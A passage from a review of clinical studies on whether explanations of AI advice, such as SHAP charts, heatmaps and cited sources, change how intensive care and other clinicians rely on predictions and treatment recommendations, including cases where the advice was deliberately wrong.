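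The advice came from a copy of the AI Clinician, a model that learned from past patients which doses of fluid and vasopressor were associated with survival. It sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 dose combinations for each. The researchers chose four cases in which its recommendation differed from what most doctors had done for similar patients. Each clinician decided the first case without advice and the second with a one-line recommendation. For the third, the display added a SHAP chart of the five variables that best explained the patient's state. For the fourth, a ranking of five possible treatments replaced the chart.

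On seven-point scales, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than as text alone, and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But they made the same choice as the model in about 42 percent of cases whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33 percent when they saw no advice. With 24 decisions in each condition, the difference from no advice is about two decisions. Clinicians always saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity might explain some of the higher ratings.

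These averages hide large differences between people, which became clear only from the transcripts:

- Seven clinicians ignored the advice in all their decisions, usually because they were already sure of their plan.
- Twelve negotiated. They took the part about fluids and dropped the part about vasopressors, changed the dose, or put off one treatment until they had seen what the other did.
- Three either followed the advice completely or overrode it, depending on how sure they felt.
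- Two accepted at least part of it every time.

Experience didn't explain how the clinicians responded. Both clinicians who always accepted something were senior physicians, but so were five of the seven who ignored everything.

The negotiators rated the advice more useful than the others did, at 4.6 against 2.8 on average, and used the explanations most. One had wanted to restart vasopressors but gave fluid after seeing from the ranking that few doctors had restarted them in similar patients. Another could not see from the SHAP chart why a low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluid over vasopressors, and went against the advice.

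In that second decision, the clinician made a sensible attempt to check the model, but the chart did not contain the information needed. The SHAP values explained why the model had placed the patient in a particular state. The model then selected a treatment for that state through a separate calculation, which the chart left out.

Explanations also took effort. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder with the treatment ranking than with no AI, with a weaker tendency in the same direction for the SHAP chart. One physician had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure, found urea on the chart instead, and spent time guessing at the connection. Clinicians who ignored the advice anyway gained little from this effort.

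When they disagreed with the model, many clinicians wanted to examine the patient again. Eleven of the 24 said, without being asked, that a bedside examination would help. One would raise the patient's legs and look at the heart with ultrasound. Raising the legs sends blood to the heart much as a fluid bolus would, but is easy to reverse. Another clinician pointed out that the model had no access to information as good as a bedside examination provides.

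### Two explanations of a correct alert

An alert requires less of staff than a treatment recommendation, because they can respond simply by going to see the patient. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about such alerts. The on-screen prototype used predictions of deterioration alerts from the Brisbane work, in which Brankovic and colleagues had already found that explanations often disagree.

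The clinicians saw two patients whose deterioration the system had predicted correctly. For each patient, two methods each listed the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. In the first case, one method ranked the vital sign that later set off the alarm first, and the other left it out. In the second case, both lists included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The captions for these screens mention two predictive methods, so the lists may have faithfully explained two different models.

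Most of the clinicians were not troubled by differences between explanations. Twelve of the 14 said in some form that an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and that they would weigh it with everything else they knew. A list headed by breathing rate would prompt the same review as one headed by blood pressure. Six said that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take the alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because finding the cause was the staff's job anyway. A senior doctor added that clinicians often reach a single conclusion from conflicting evidence.

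The tolerance had limits. Three people warned that ambiguous factors could confuse them, and the same senior doctor said that information out of context might be enough to make him or her less certain. Nearly everyone trusted a system more when its output matched their own thinking. One neonatal specialist preferred one of the two lists for that reason, which is a judgement of plausibility. These counts include only people who happened to raise a point in conversation, so the others didn't necessarily disagree.

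The clinicians most missed seeing how values changed over time. Ten of them wanted information they could act on, such as physiological trends, instead of routine single figures. Length of stay, which often ranks high in explanations of these models, annoyed one senior nurse because everybody knows that long stays bring complications. Listing it may be a faithful explanation, but staff can't change how long a patient has already been in hospital. "Breathing rate" alone isn't much more useful, because a rate that has risen from 16 to 24 since noon calls for a different response from one that has fallen from 30 to 24.

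The clinicians asked to see what was happening to the patient, and only some of that relates to how the model reached its score. A relevance map that includes the measurements would meet this request, but so would a plain trend chart. Nine clinicians also wanted the patient's history and other illnesses, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

### Sound practice or a missing check

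The clinicians' tolerance may be sensible. An alert that only sends someone to the bedside needs to identify the right patient. If its explanation names the wrong vital sign, the examination will probably correct the error within minutes, using evidence the model didn't have. Deborah's doctors treated the valve flag in much this way, as did the clinicians who wanted to settle a disagreement with a leg raise and an ultrasound.

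A more worrying interpretation is that clinicians don't use explanations to check the model. If explanations are meant to expose errors, clinicians should treat two conflicting lists as a warning, because at least one may misdescribe the model. The nurse who would take an alert seriously whatever its explanation is being careful, but an explanation can't help her recognise a false alarm.

Rahman and colleagues lean towards a third description, in which clinicians use discrepancies to scrutinise the output. Their interviews offer some support, since participants said that a plausible explanation might make them reconsider. But the study could not test whether such scrutiny works. Every prediction was correct, so a clinician who examined both lists closely and one who ignored them would have reached the same right answer. Telling the two apart would have required some false alarms among the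 predictions. The clinicians were also discussing a prototype on a desktop computer, and the interviews recorded what they said they would do rather than whether they relied on the model in practice.

The two main readings are compatible. Going to the patient is sound practice because it doesn't depend on the explanation, but this also means the explanation does little to catch errors. Some clinicians in the 2023 study did try to test the model's reasoning against their own, though the advice in that study concerned treatment. For alerts, the bedside review seems to provide nearly all of the protection against errors.

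That is acceptable only as long as the review happens. The Australian clinicians stressed that too many false alarms would wear down their trust and attention, and a tired team may start using the explanation to decide which alerts can wait. The examination also has to cover more than the explanation does. If the list for the woman with pneumonia includes only her oxygen, a hurried doctor might adjust the ventilation, feel the alert has been dealt with, and miss her mottled knees.

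When the score is low, no alert goes off and nobody has a new reason to visit the patient. A reassuring explanation may then be the only part of the system that a doctor looks at, and not caring whether it is right could lead to harm.

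## Whether explanations change judgements and prescriptions

Asking doctors to think aloud can reveal how an explanation affects their reasoning, but a few dozen transcripts can't show how much explanations change decisions on average. Measuring that requires many decisions on comparable cases, some made with the model's advice but without its explanation.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

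Imagine that 90 doctors each receive the record of the woman with pneumonia up to 20:00 and choose her norepinephrine dose for the next hour. Thirty see only the record, thirty also see the dose that a model recommends, and thirty see the same recommended dose with a chart of the measurements behind it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| What the doctors saw | Average dose chosen (µg/kg/min) |
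|---|---|
| Record | 0.22 |
| Record and recommended dose | 0.27 |
| Record, recommended dose and explanation | 0.28 |

In this example, the recommendation raised the dose by 0.05 and the explanation raised it by another 0.01. An experiment without the middle group would show only the combined difference of 0.06, and readers could easily attribute all of it to the explanation.

Researchers often put every doctor through all three conditions instead, because this requires fewer doctors and cancels out differences between cautious and bold ones. But if everyone sees the explanation last, an improvement may come from practice, and if the same patient returns in each condition, it may come from a second or third look at the case. Researchers can avoid both problems by varying the order of the conditions and giving each doctor different patients in each one.

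Even a well-run comparison can't show whether doctors responded to the explanation's content or just to its presence. Testing this would require another group of doctors who see a meaningless chart instead of the explanation.

### Weight on advice

For estimates such as a probability or a dose, researchers can calculate how far each doctor moved towards the advice. The usual measure is the weight on advice:

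weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a doctor first gives a patient a 60 percent chance of survival, the system gives 80 percent, and the doctor settles on 64 percent, the weight is (60 − 64) / (60 − 80) = 0.2. The doctor moved a fifth of the way towards the system's estimate. A weight of 0 means she kept her estimate, 0.5 means she moved halfway to the system's, and 1 means she adopted it. A negative weight means she moved away from it.

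The formula fails if the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, and it can give extreme weights if the two are close. A doctor who starts at 79 percent, sees advice of 80 and ends at 82 gets a weight of 3. Researchers therefore drop such cases or limit the weight to between 0 and 1. The average weight can also mislead, because it is 0.5 both when half the doctors ignore the advice and half adopt it, and when every doctor moves halfway towards it.

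Weight on advice measures reliance more directly than many other measures do. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists it among the behavioural measures in user studies, along with changed decisions, adherence to recommendations and time taken. Time is the weakest of these because a doctor may decide faster either when the explanation is clear or when she has stopped reading it.

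### Survival estimates with a random explanation

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, used this measure with 32 physicians (21 residents and 11 staff physicians) at a university hospital in Vienna. Each had four hours to work through 59 paper records of real, critically ill ward patients. The physicians were to imagine a pandemic in which intensive care beds were scarce. For each patient, they estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, reviewed the record again and gave a final estimate. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

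The physicians saw estimates from a formula based on a risk score for COVID-19, but they believed the estimates came from two artificial intelligence systems, one of which also gave explanations. Both supposed systems gave the same estimate for each patient, and the researchers chose at random which one a physician saw each time. The one with explanations added a chart of influential factors, some real and some fictional, with all values generated at random.

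The final estimates were a median of 4 percentage points closer to the advice than the first ones. The median weight on advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.115). In 30 percent of cases, the physician didn't change the estimate. The median weight in the remaining cases was 0.5, so the physicians tended either to ignore the advice or to move about halfway towards it. Some of the change may have come from rereading the record, which can't be ruled out because no group reread it without advice. But rereading would affect the estimates equally with and without the explanation.

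A difference of four percentage points in the final estimate could change whether a patient is admitted to intensive care. In Laxar and colleagues' statistical model, a patient with a final estimate of about 51 percent had an even chance of admission. An estimate of about 55 percent implies a chance of roughly 64 percent.

At the end of the session, the physicians rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. At least seven months later, the researchers asked them how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 to the system with explanations and 4 to the one without. The difference was statistically significant, but memories that old are weak evidence. If they are accurate, a random chart made the system seem more trustworthy without making physicians follow it more.

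The experiment is good evidence on whether the mere appearance of an explanation makes hurried doctors rely more on a number, and it gives no sign that it does. It did not test whether faithful explanations have an effect, because the chart contained no information about why the system had given its estimate, so even a physician who studied it carefully could learn nothing useful. Some physicians did question the factors in the chart, which may have made them more sceptical. Laxar and colleagues also planned the study to detect a difference of 0.2 in the weight, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

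### Doses of fluid and vasopressor

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger experiment that used real model output. The participants were 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Each saw 16 patients with sepsis on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose a fluid rate and a vasopressor dose for each patient's next hour. The screen showed tables of measurements and a graph of how some of them had changed.

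The 12 main cases fell into four arms. In the first, doctors saw only the patient's data. In the second, they also saw which doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state. The third arm showed the doses that the AI Clinician recommended, and the fourth added an explanation. The same patient appeared in different arms for different doctors, so Nagendran and colleagues could measure how far each kind of information shifted the dose from what doctors chose for that patient with the data alone.

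| Added information | Shift in fluid (mL/h) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.87) | 0.04 (p = 0.20) |
| AI recommendation | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

A shift of 0.05 is substantial, nearly a quarter of the norepinephrine dose that the woman with pneumonia receives at 20:00. But the recommendation alone produced the whole shift. The doctors also took about the same time in every arm, 79 to 83 seconds per case, so they either read the explanation quickly or paid it little attention.

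These shifts are absolute differences, so 50 mL more and 50 mL less count the same, and chance differences between groups of doctors make the shifts larger. That may be why the 70 mL shift for other doctors' doses was not statistically significant. The figures also don't show whether doctors moved towards the recommendation or away from it.

Doctors' doses varied more when the recommended dose was higher than what they chose unaided, perhaps because only some of them raised their dose to follow it, and varied less when it was lower. The same pattern appeared when doctors saw other doctors' doses or recommendations with explanations. A hospital that hoped to standardise treatment with such a system could therefore make treatment more varied for some patients.

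The kind of explanation probably matters a good deal here. This one listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for her state, the group of similar patients in which the AI Clinician had placed her. It showed how she was typical of that group, but not why patients in the group should get more fluid. In the later think-aloud study on sepsis, features a patient shared with similar cases had no visible effect on doctors' reasoning either. Several of Nagendran and colleagues' participants commented that the listed variables didn't seem physiologically plausible.

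Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor open to persuasion, or the doctors may have decided early on whether to use the explanations and then stopped thinking about them. The experiment can't distinguish between these, since it recorded only the doses and the questionnaire answers. The doctors also couldn't examine a patient or try a small dose and watch the effect. Two simulation studies, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, moved such decisions to a mock intensive care unit.

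The result agrees with the smaller experiment in which 24 clinicians followed the same model equally often with and without an explanation. In both studies, the explanation left out how the model chose the treatment.

### Blood orders and acceptance

An explanation in clinical terms may be more persuasive. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions on short written cases before and after seeing advice. The advice gave the result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. There were six cases for each version, and the researchers balanced the order.

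Clinicians accepted the advice more with the clinical explanation than with either of the other versions, so explanations can affect reliance. A list of SHAP values might show a surgeon that haemoglobin contributed +0.8 to the result, whereas a clinical explanation might be that the patient is anaemic and faces an operation that usually causes heavy bleeding. The surgeon can use the clinical explanation without knowing anything about the model.

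The same quality makes the result hard to interpret. A clinical explanation is almost by design more plausible than a list of scores, and clinicians may accept advice because the reason sounds right, whether or not the model used it. Suppose a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, but orders four after the system recommends four and gives a well-written reason. If the patient bleeds heavily, the explanation has helped. But a measure of acceptance also counts the order as a success when he needs only two units and the explanation has led her to reserve blood that someone else may need.

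Simple arithmetic shows when greater reliance helps. If w is the weight on advice, then

final error = (1 − w) × own error + w × advice error

where an error is negative if the estimate is too low and positive if it is too high. Take an estimate of how many days a pregnancy has lasted. The true answer is 200, the clinician first says 180 and the model says 210, so their errors are −20 and +10. With a weight of 0.5, the final estimate is 195 and the error shrinks to −5. An explanation that persuaded the clinician to adopt the model's answer completely would raise the weight to 1 and double the size of the error, to +10. If the clinician had said 200 in the first place, any movement towards the model would have made the estimate worse.

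### Three-way comparisons with a reference answer

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need cases with a known right answer or a good substitute for one. Two experiments outside critical care used such cases and also measured all three conditions.

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate by eye how far along a pregnancy was from ultrasound images of the fetal head. They judged 65 images unaided, then with the model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation marked parts of the image and showed similar parts of images from the training data. At least a day passed between stages.

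In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, with at least a week between conditions. The reference was the dose three endocrinologists had agreed on. The explanation listed up to ten factors, and the researchers had adjusted the method until endocrinologists found its output consistent with medical knowledge.

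| | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of pregnancy: average error (days) | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Length of pregnancy: confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Insulin: average error (units) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Insulin: confidence (1–10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

In the ultrasound study, the model's estimate reduced the clinicians' error by 7.8 days, and the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to copy it. They weren't experts at this task, since sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. This may help explain why their weight on advice, 0.65 without the explanation and 0.71 with it, was about twice that of the physicians in Vienna.

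Nicolson and colleagues also checked whether each clinician relied on the model appropriately, which meant moving closer to a model estimate that was better than the clinician's own, or not moving closer to one that was worse. The share of appropriate responses was 65.8 percent without the explanation and 69.2 percent with it, but this difference was also not significant.

The average effect was small, but some individual effects were larger. With the explanation, six clinicians became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Some of this spread must be chance, but an explanation that helps some clinicians and distracts others would show little benefit on average.

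In the insulin study, adding the explanation reduced the error by about as much as the recommended dose did. He and colleagues found a significant improvement over no advice with the dose and explanation together, but not with the dose alone. From this they suggest that explanations may be indispensable in some settings. That doesn't follow, because the difference between the dose alone (an error of 1.01 units) and the dose with the explanation (0.89 units) was not significant, though the explanation may still have helped. The benefit was concentrated among the four junior clinicians, and it weakened or reversed in a small test with deliberately scrambled explanations, which suggests that they were reading the content.

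All participants in both experiments saw the conditions in the same order and judged the same cases three times, so practice could account for some of the gains in accuracy and confidence. The insulin result measures agreement with specialists, and the explanations had been fitted to specialists' reasoning. It is therefore less certain that the prescriptions would have controlled patients' blood sugar better.

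A doctor can also benefit from advice without following it. In an experiment that Sivaraman and colleagues published in October 2026, 228 American critical care physicians each made six complex decisions about treating sepsis with the help of an imperfect model. Those who saw its simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3 percent of decisions, though always following the recommendations would have led to the best treatment in only 31.8 percent. Physicians given a less prescriptive form of advice chose the best treatment in 42.9 percent. The researchers think that weak recommendations prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. Weight on advice would miss this effect, because a physician who rejects bad advice and finds a better treatment is counted as hardly influenced by the advice. The three forms of advice differed in how much reasoning they left to the physician,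 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of an explanation.

### What doctors report and what they do

Most of the evidence that clinicians like explanations comes from questionnaires, which are much cheaper than experiments on decisions. Questionnaires would be a reasonable substitute for those experiments if the people who found explanations useful were also the ones whose decisions changed.

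Nagendran and colleagues asked the doctors after the experiment how useful the explanations had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave an average of 1.97 and doctors in training 2.22. Neither these ratings nor a favourable attitude to AI before the experiment was related to how close a doctor's doses came to the explained recommendations. The researchers conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations.

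Their test split twelve cases across four arms, so each doctor saw only about three with explanations, too few to describe any one doctor's behaviour reliably. Closeness to the recommended dose also doesn't show influence, because a doctor who would have chosen that dose anyway counts as fully compliant.

Other experiments found links between participants' ratings and their decisions. In Vienna, the more physicians said the software had influenced them, the further they had moved towards its advice (r = 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Stated trust was more weakly correlated with this movement (r = 0.56). In the blood-ordering experiment, trust and satisfaction correlated positively with acceptance. Among the ten ultrasound clinicians, those who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to become more accurate with them (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error).

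Part of the conflict arises because the questions were about different things. The physicians in Vienna could tell how much they had followed the computer's advice, which is fairly easy to notice after just changing 59 estimates. Judging what an explanation added is harder, because a doctor never sees what she would have done with the advice alone. The same physicians remembered having more trust in the system that came with explanations, yet they had followed it no further than the other one. Self-reports may therefore help identify who takes advice, but they give little indication of whether the explanation made a difference.

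The ultrasound result is the main evidence against this view. It comes from only ten people, but each had used the explanations on 65 images, so they had far more experience to judge from than the dosing doctors. Even there, nothing the researchers asked before the explanation stage, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit. A hospital could perhaps use such ratings to decide who should keep the explanations on after a trial period, but not to decide beforehand whether to buy the system.

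This weakens the case for relevance maps in particular. The critical care nurses and physicians said that relevance scores increased their trust and understanding, but self-reports of this kind did not predict dosing.

### Predicting a drop in oxygen during surgery

In all of these experiments, the advice was about a patient at a single moment. An older experiment in anaesthesia is closer to the task of following a patient's course. During an operation, an anaesthetist watches the patient's oxygen saturation minute by minute, but the monitor shows a drop only once it has begun.

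Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, trained a system called Prescience on records from more than 50,000 operations at two hospitals. Before an operation, it estimates the risk that the patient's blood oxygen saturation will fall to 92 percent or lower during the procedure. During the operation, it repeatedly estimates the risk that this will happen in the next five minutes. It explains each estimate with Shapley values, showing factors that raise the risk in purple and those that lower it in green. In one example, the estimated risk jumped mainly because the patient was moving less air with each breath, and her saturation fell soon afterwards.

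Five anaesthetists tested the system on recorded operations. They estimated relative risk for 198 patients before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each anaesthetist had the system's help for about half of the cases and only the ordinary data for the rest, so nobody judged the same case twice. The table gives the AUROC for each condition.

| | Before surgery | Next five minutes |
|---|---|---|
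| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with score and explanation | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| System alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large and very unlikely to be due to chance on these cases, but five people are too few to represent anaesthetists in general. The researchers estimated that if anaesthetists now anticipate 15 percent of such drops, they could anticipate 30 percent with the system. This estimate assumes that doctors would respond in an operating theatre as they did to the recordings, in which about a third of the chosen moments came just before a drop.

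The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk score, because the anaesthetists always saw the two together. The gain could have come entirely from the score. Someone who simply averaged her own estimate with that of a more accurate system would usually end up between the two in accuracy, as the assisted anaesthetists did. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists departed from the system's estimate, they were more often wrong than right. If the explanations had helped them recognise the system's mistakes, one would expect their departures to improve on its estimates overall.

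The calculation combines several running summaries of each measurement, covering seconds to minutes, into one relevance score, so this explanation also did not show relevance over time. An anaesthetist could see that air per breath had raised the risk, but not which minute had mattered most. The display did show the course of the oxygen saturation. The researchers drew another chart that lines up the explanations from successive moments, much like the Danish chart for mortality, but the anaesthetists in the test used the compact version.

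No later experiment in critical care or anaesthesia appears to have given some doctors a changing risk score and others the same score with a relevance map over time. The test of AICare in kidney medicine couldn't separate the effect of the score from that of the explanation either. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026), based on a literature search up to March 2026, lists the lack of prospective trial evidence among the field's critical gaps.

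The insulin experiment is the closest substitute. Its model used blood sugar readings and insulin doses from the previous three days, so the explanation could include a particular earlier reading or dose. The clinicians had also chosen doses from the recommendation alone. But they saw a list of factors instead of a map, and their task was much more orderly than the doctor's at 20:00. Blood sugar readings come at set times around meals, and each one bears directly on the next insulin dose. The doctor treating the woman with pneumonia must judge whether the treatment is failing from a falling urine output and a rising norepinephrine dose, and those two rows could look the same whether she needs more fluid or less.

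## When the prediction is wrong and the explanation looks right

A good model makes few mistakes, so they have little effect on an average over many decisions. Some researchers have therefore deliberately shown clinicians wrong advice.

### Thirty disagreements

Suppose a clinician and a model disagree about 30 patients. The model is right about 20 of them and the clinician about 10. If she switches to the model's answer half the time, whoever is right, she gains 10 correct answers and loses 5. If an explanation persuades her to switch 80 percent of the time, she gains 16 and loses 8, so she does better overall but gives up more answers that were correct.

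| Model right in | Switches when model is right | Switches when model is wrong | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| 20 of 30 | 80% | 80% | 16 | 8 | +8 |
| 10 of 30 | 50% | 50% | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| 10 of 30 | 80% | 80% | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 10 of 30 | 80% | 30% | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The same persuasion does more harm than good when the model is right in only 10 of the 30 cases. To protect against a model's errors, an explanation has to raise switching more when the model is right than when it is wrong, and preferably reduce it in the latter case. The explanation in the last row does both, which makes even the poor model slightly useful. The table counts all mistakes equally, although one dangerous dose can outweigh several small improvements.

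A model's record can vary between groups of patients. Before their trial of sepsis advice, Sivaraman and colleagues compared their model's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. Overall, the recommended treatments were associated with better outcomes, but this advantage disappeared in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors most want help with such patients, so an explanation that makes them follow the model more often might do the most harm in these cases.

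### True details behind a wrong conclusion

Every detail in the explanation of a wrong prediction can be true. Suppose a model without inputs for norepinephrine, urine output or extra oxygen gives the woman with pneumonia a low risk at 20:00. The blue cells on its relevance map mark her higher blood pressure, slower heart rate and lower temperature. The doctor checks all three against the chart and finds them correct. The map may also be faithful to the model, but it can only show the model's inputs, so it omits the information that would correct the prediction.

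Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured the effect of apparent support in a dermatology experiment where the explanations were cited sources instead of relevance scores. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

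The table shows how often physicians abandoned their first answer when only one side was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong at first | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right at first | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians switched to the model's answer more often when a source seemed to support it, by 43 percentage points when the model was right and 57 points when it was wrong. With that apparent support, they switched almost as often to a wrong answer as to a right one. The sources were still somewhat informative, because physicians found support for 71 percent of the right answers in these disagreements and 48 percent of the wrong ones.

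The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not assign support at random. A physician who was already leaning towards the model's answer may have been quicker to find support for it, despite instructions to judge the answer and its support separately. No group saw the answers without sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the switching the sources caused.

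### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The closest evidence from critical care comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. In a mock unit in London, 38 intensive care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, using a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a handover note. A researcher played the nurse. The physicians chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine for the next hour, saw an AI recommendation with four explanations, and chose again.

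The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Each physician saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. Physicians then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. Counting cases in which the physician asked for a senior or second opinion raises the unsafe share to 92 percent. The abstract compares this 92 percent with the 29 percent for safe advice, but the 29 percent leaves out such requests, so 83 percent is the fairer figure to use. Physicians had also asked for another opinion in 40 percent of cases before seeing any advice, so some of the added cases are weak evidence of how they reacted to it.

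Physicians recognised most of the unsafe doses but let about one in six through. The researchers had deliberately made these doses extreme, and they warn that this may overstate how often physicians would stop bad advice. A dose that is 30 percent too high is harder to recognise than one four times too high.

A physician who rejects unsafe advice may still be influenced by it, for example by prescribing a higher dose than she had planned. The weight physicians gave to advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. They changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, probably because the unsafe doses were further from what they had first chosen.

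The nurse had less influence. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script and tried three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the dose. This worked with two of the 38 physicians, both junior.

### Where the physicians looked

To find out whether the explanations had helped physicians reject unsafe doses, the researchers recorded their eye movements. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* reports the results for the 19 physicians with usable recordings. On average, they fixated on the AI screen 962 times per unsafe case and 704 times per safe case. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Physicians fixated on the average explanation 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. This was not a clear increase, but with so few physicians, the experiment could easily have missed a real one.

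The physicians also didn't look more at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after unsafe advice. They may have remembered what they had seen there minutes earlier.

This experiment could hardly test whether explanations reveal bad advice, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe, so studying them for longer would not have helped a physician tell which it was. The results suggest that physicians can reject most extreme doses using their own knowledge, but do not show whether an explanation that revealed a flaw would have helped them reject the rest.

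After the experiment, the physicians rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their ratings of the four types of explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at each. This adds to the doubts that Nagendran and colleagues' earlier dosing experiment raised about self-reports.

### Heatmaps meant to expose a biased model

In an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians explanations that revealed a flaw in an AI model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients, mostly outside intensive care. They read short cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary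 disease was a cause.

Each clinician saw two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the prediction. Without a model, clinicians were right in 73.0 percent of their judgements. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

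| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the loss from the biased models by only about two points, which could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2). Even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the loss. According to The Hospitalist, the loss without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions that patients didn't have.

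These explanations looked wrong. In patients over 80, the heatmap might highlight low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the predictions. The result seriously weakens the argument that implausible explanations are useful as a warning.

One reason may be that the warning was hard to interpret. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs has to work out that the model responds to thin bones, that thin bones are a sign of age, and that age is therefore raising the pneumonia score. A relevance map of measurements would make this easier because its rows are labelled, so the clinician would see a deep red row marked "age". Clinicians still might not act on it, since age can be a good reason for a high risk score.

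### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Explanations that listed named factors did no better in psychiatry. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made 17 decisions, 12 of them with a simulated recommendation. One third of the recommendations were wrong, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease from high blood pressure.

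Recommendations came with either no explanation or one of three kinds. The feature-based explanation listed four items from the patient's history. Another kind gave prescribing rules, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. A placebo explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on diagnosis codes. Five specialists had rated every drug as a best, fair or poor choice, and clinicians scored 1, 0.5 or 0 accordingly. Without any recommendation, clinicians averaged 0.357.

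| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice with the feature-based explanation scored 0.262, the only combination significantly below the unaided score of 0.357. The fair comparison for judging the explanation's effect is wrong advice without one, which scored 0.298, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Wrong advice clearly did harm and the explanations did not prevent it, but it is uncertain whether the list of features added to the harm. Nicolson and colleagues therefore claim slightly more than the experiment shows when they cite it as evidence that explanations of wrong predictions made decisions worse.

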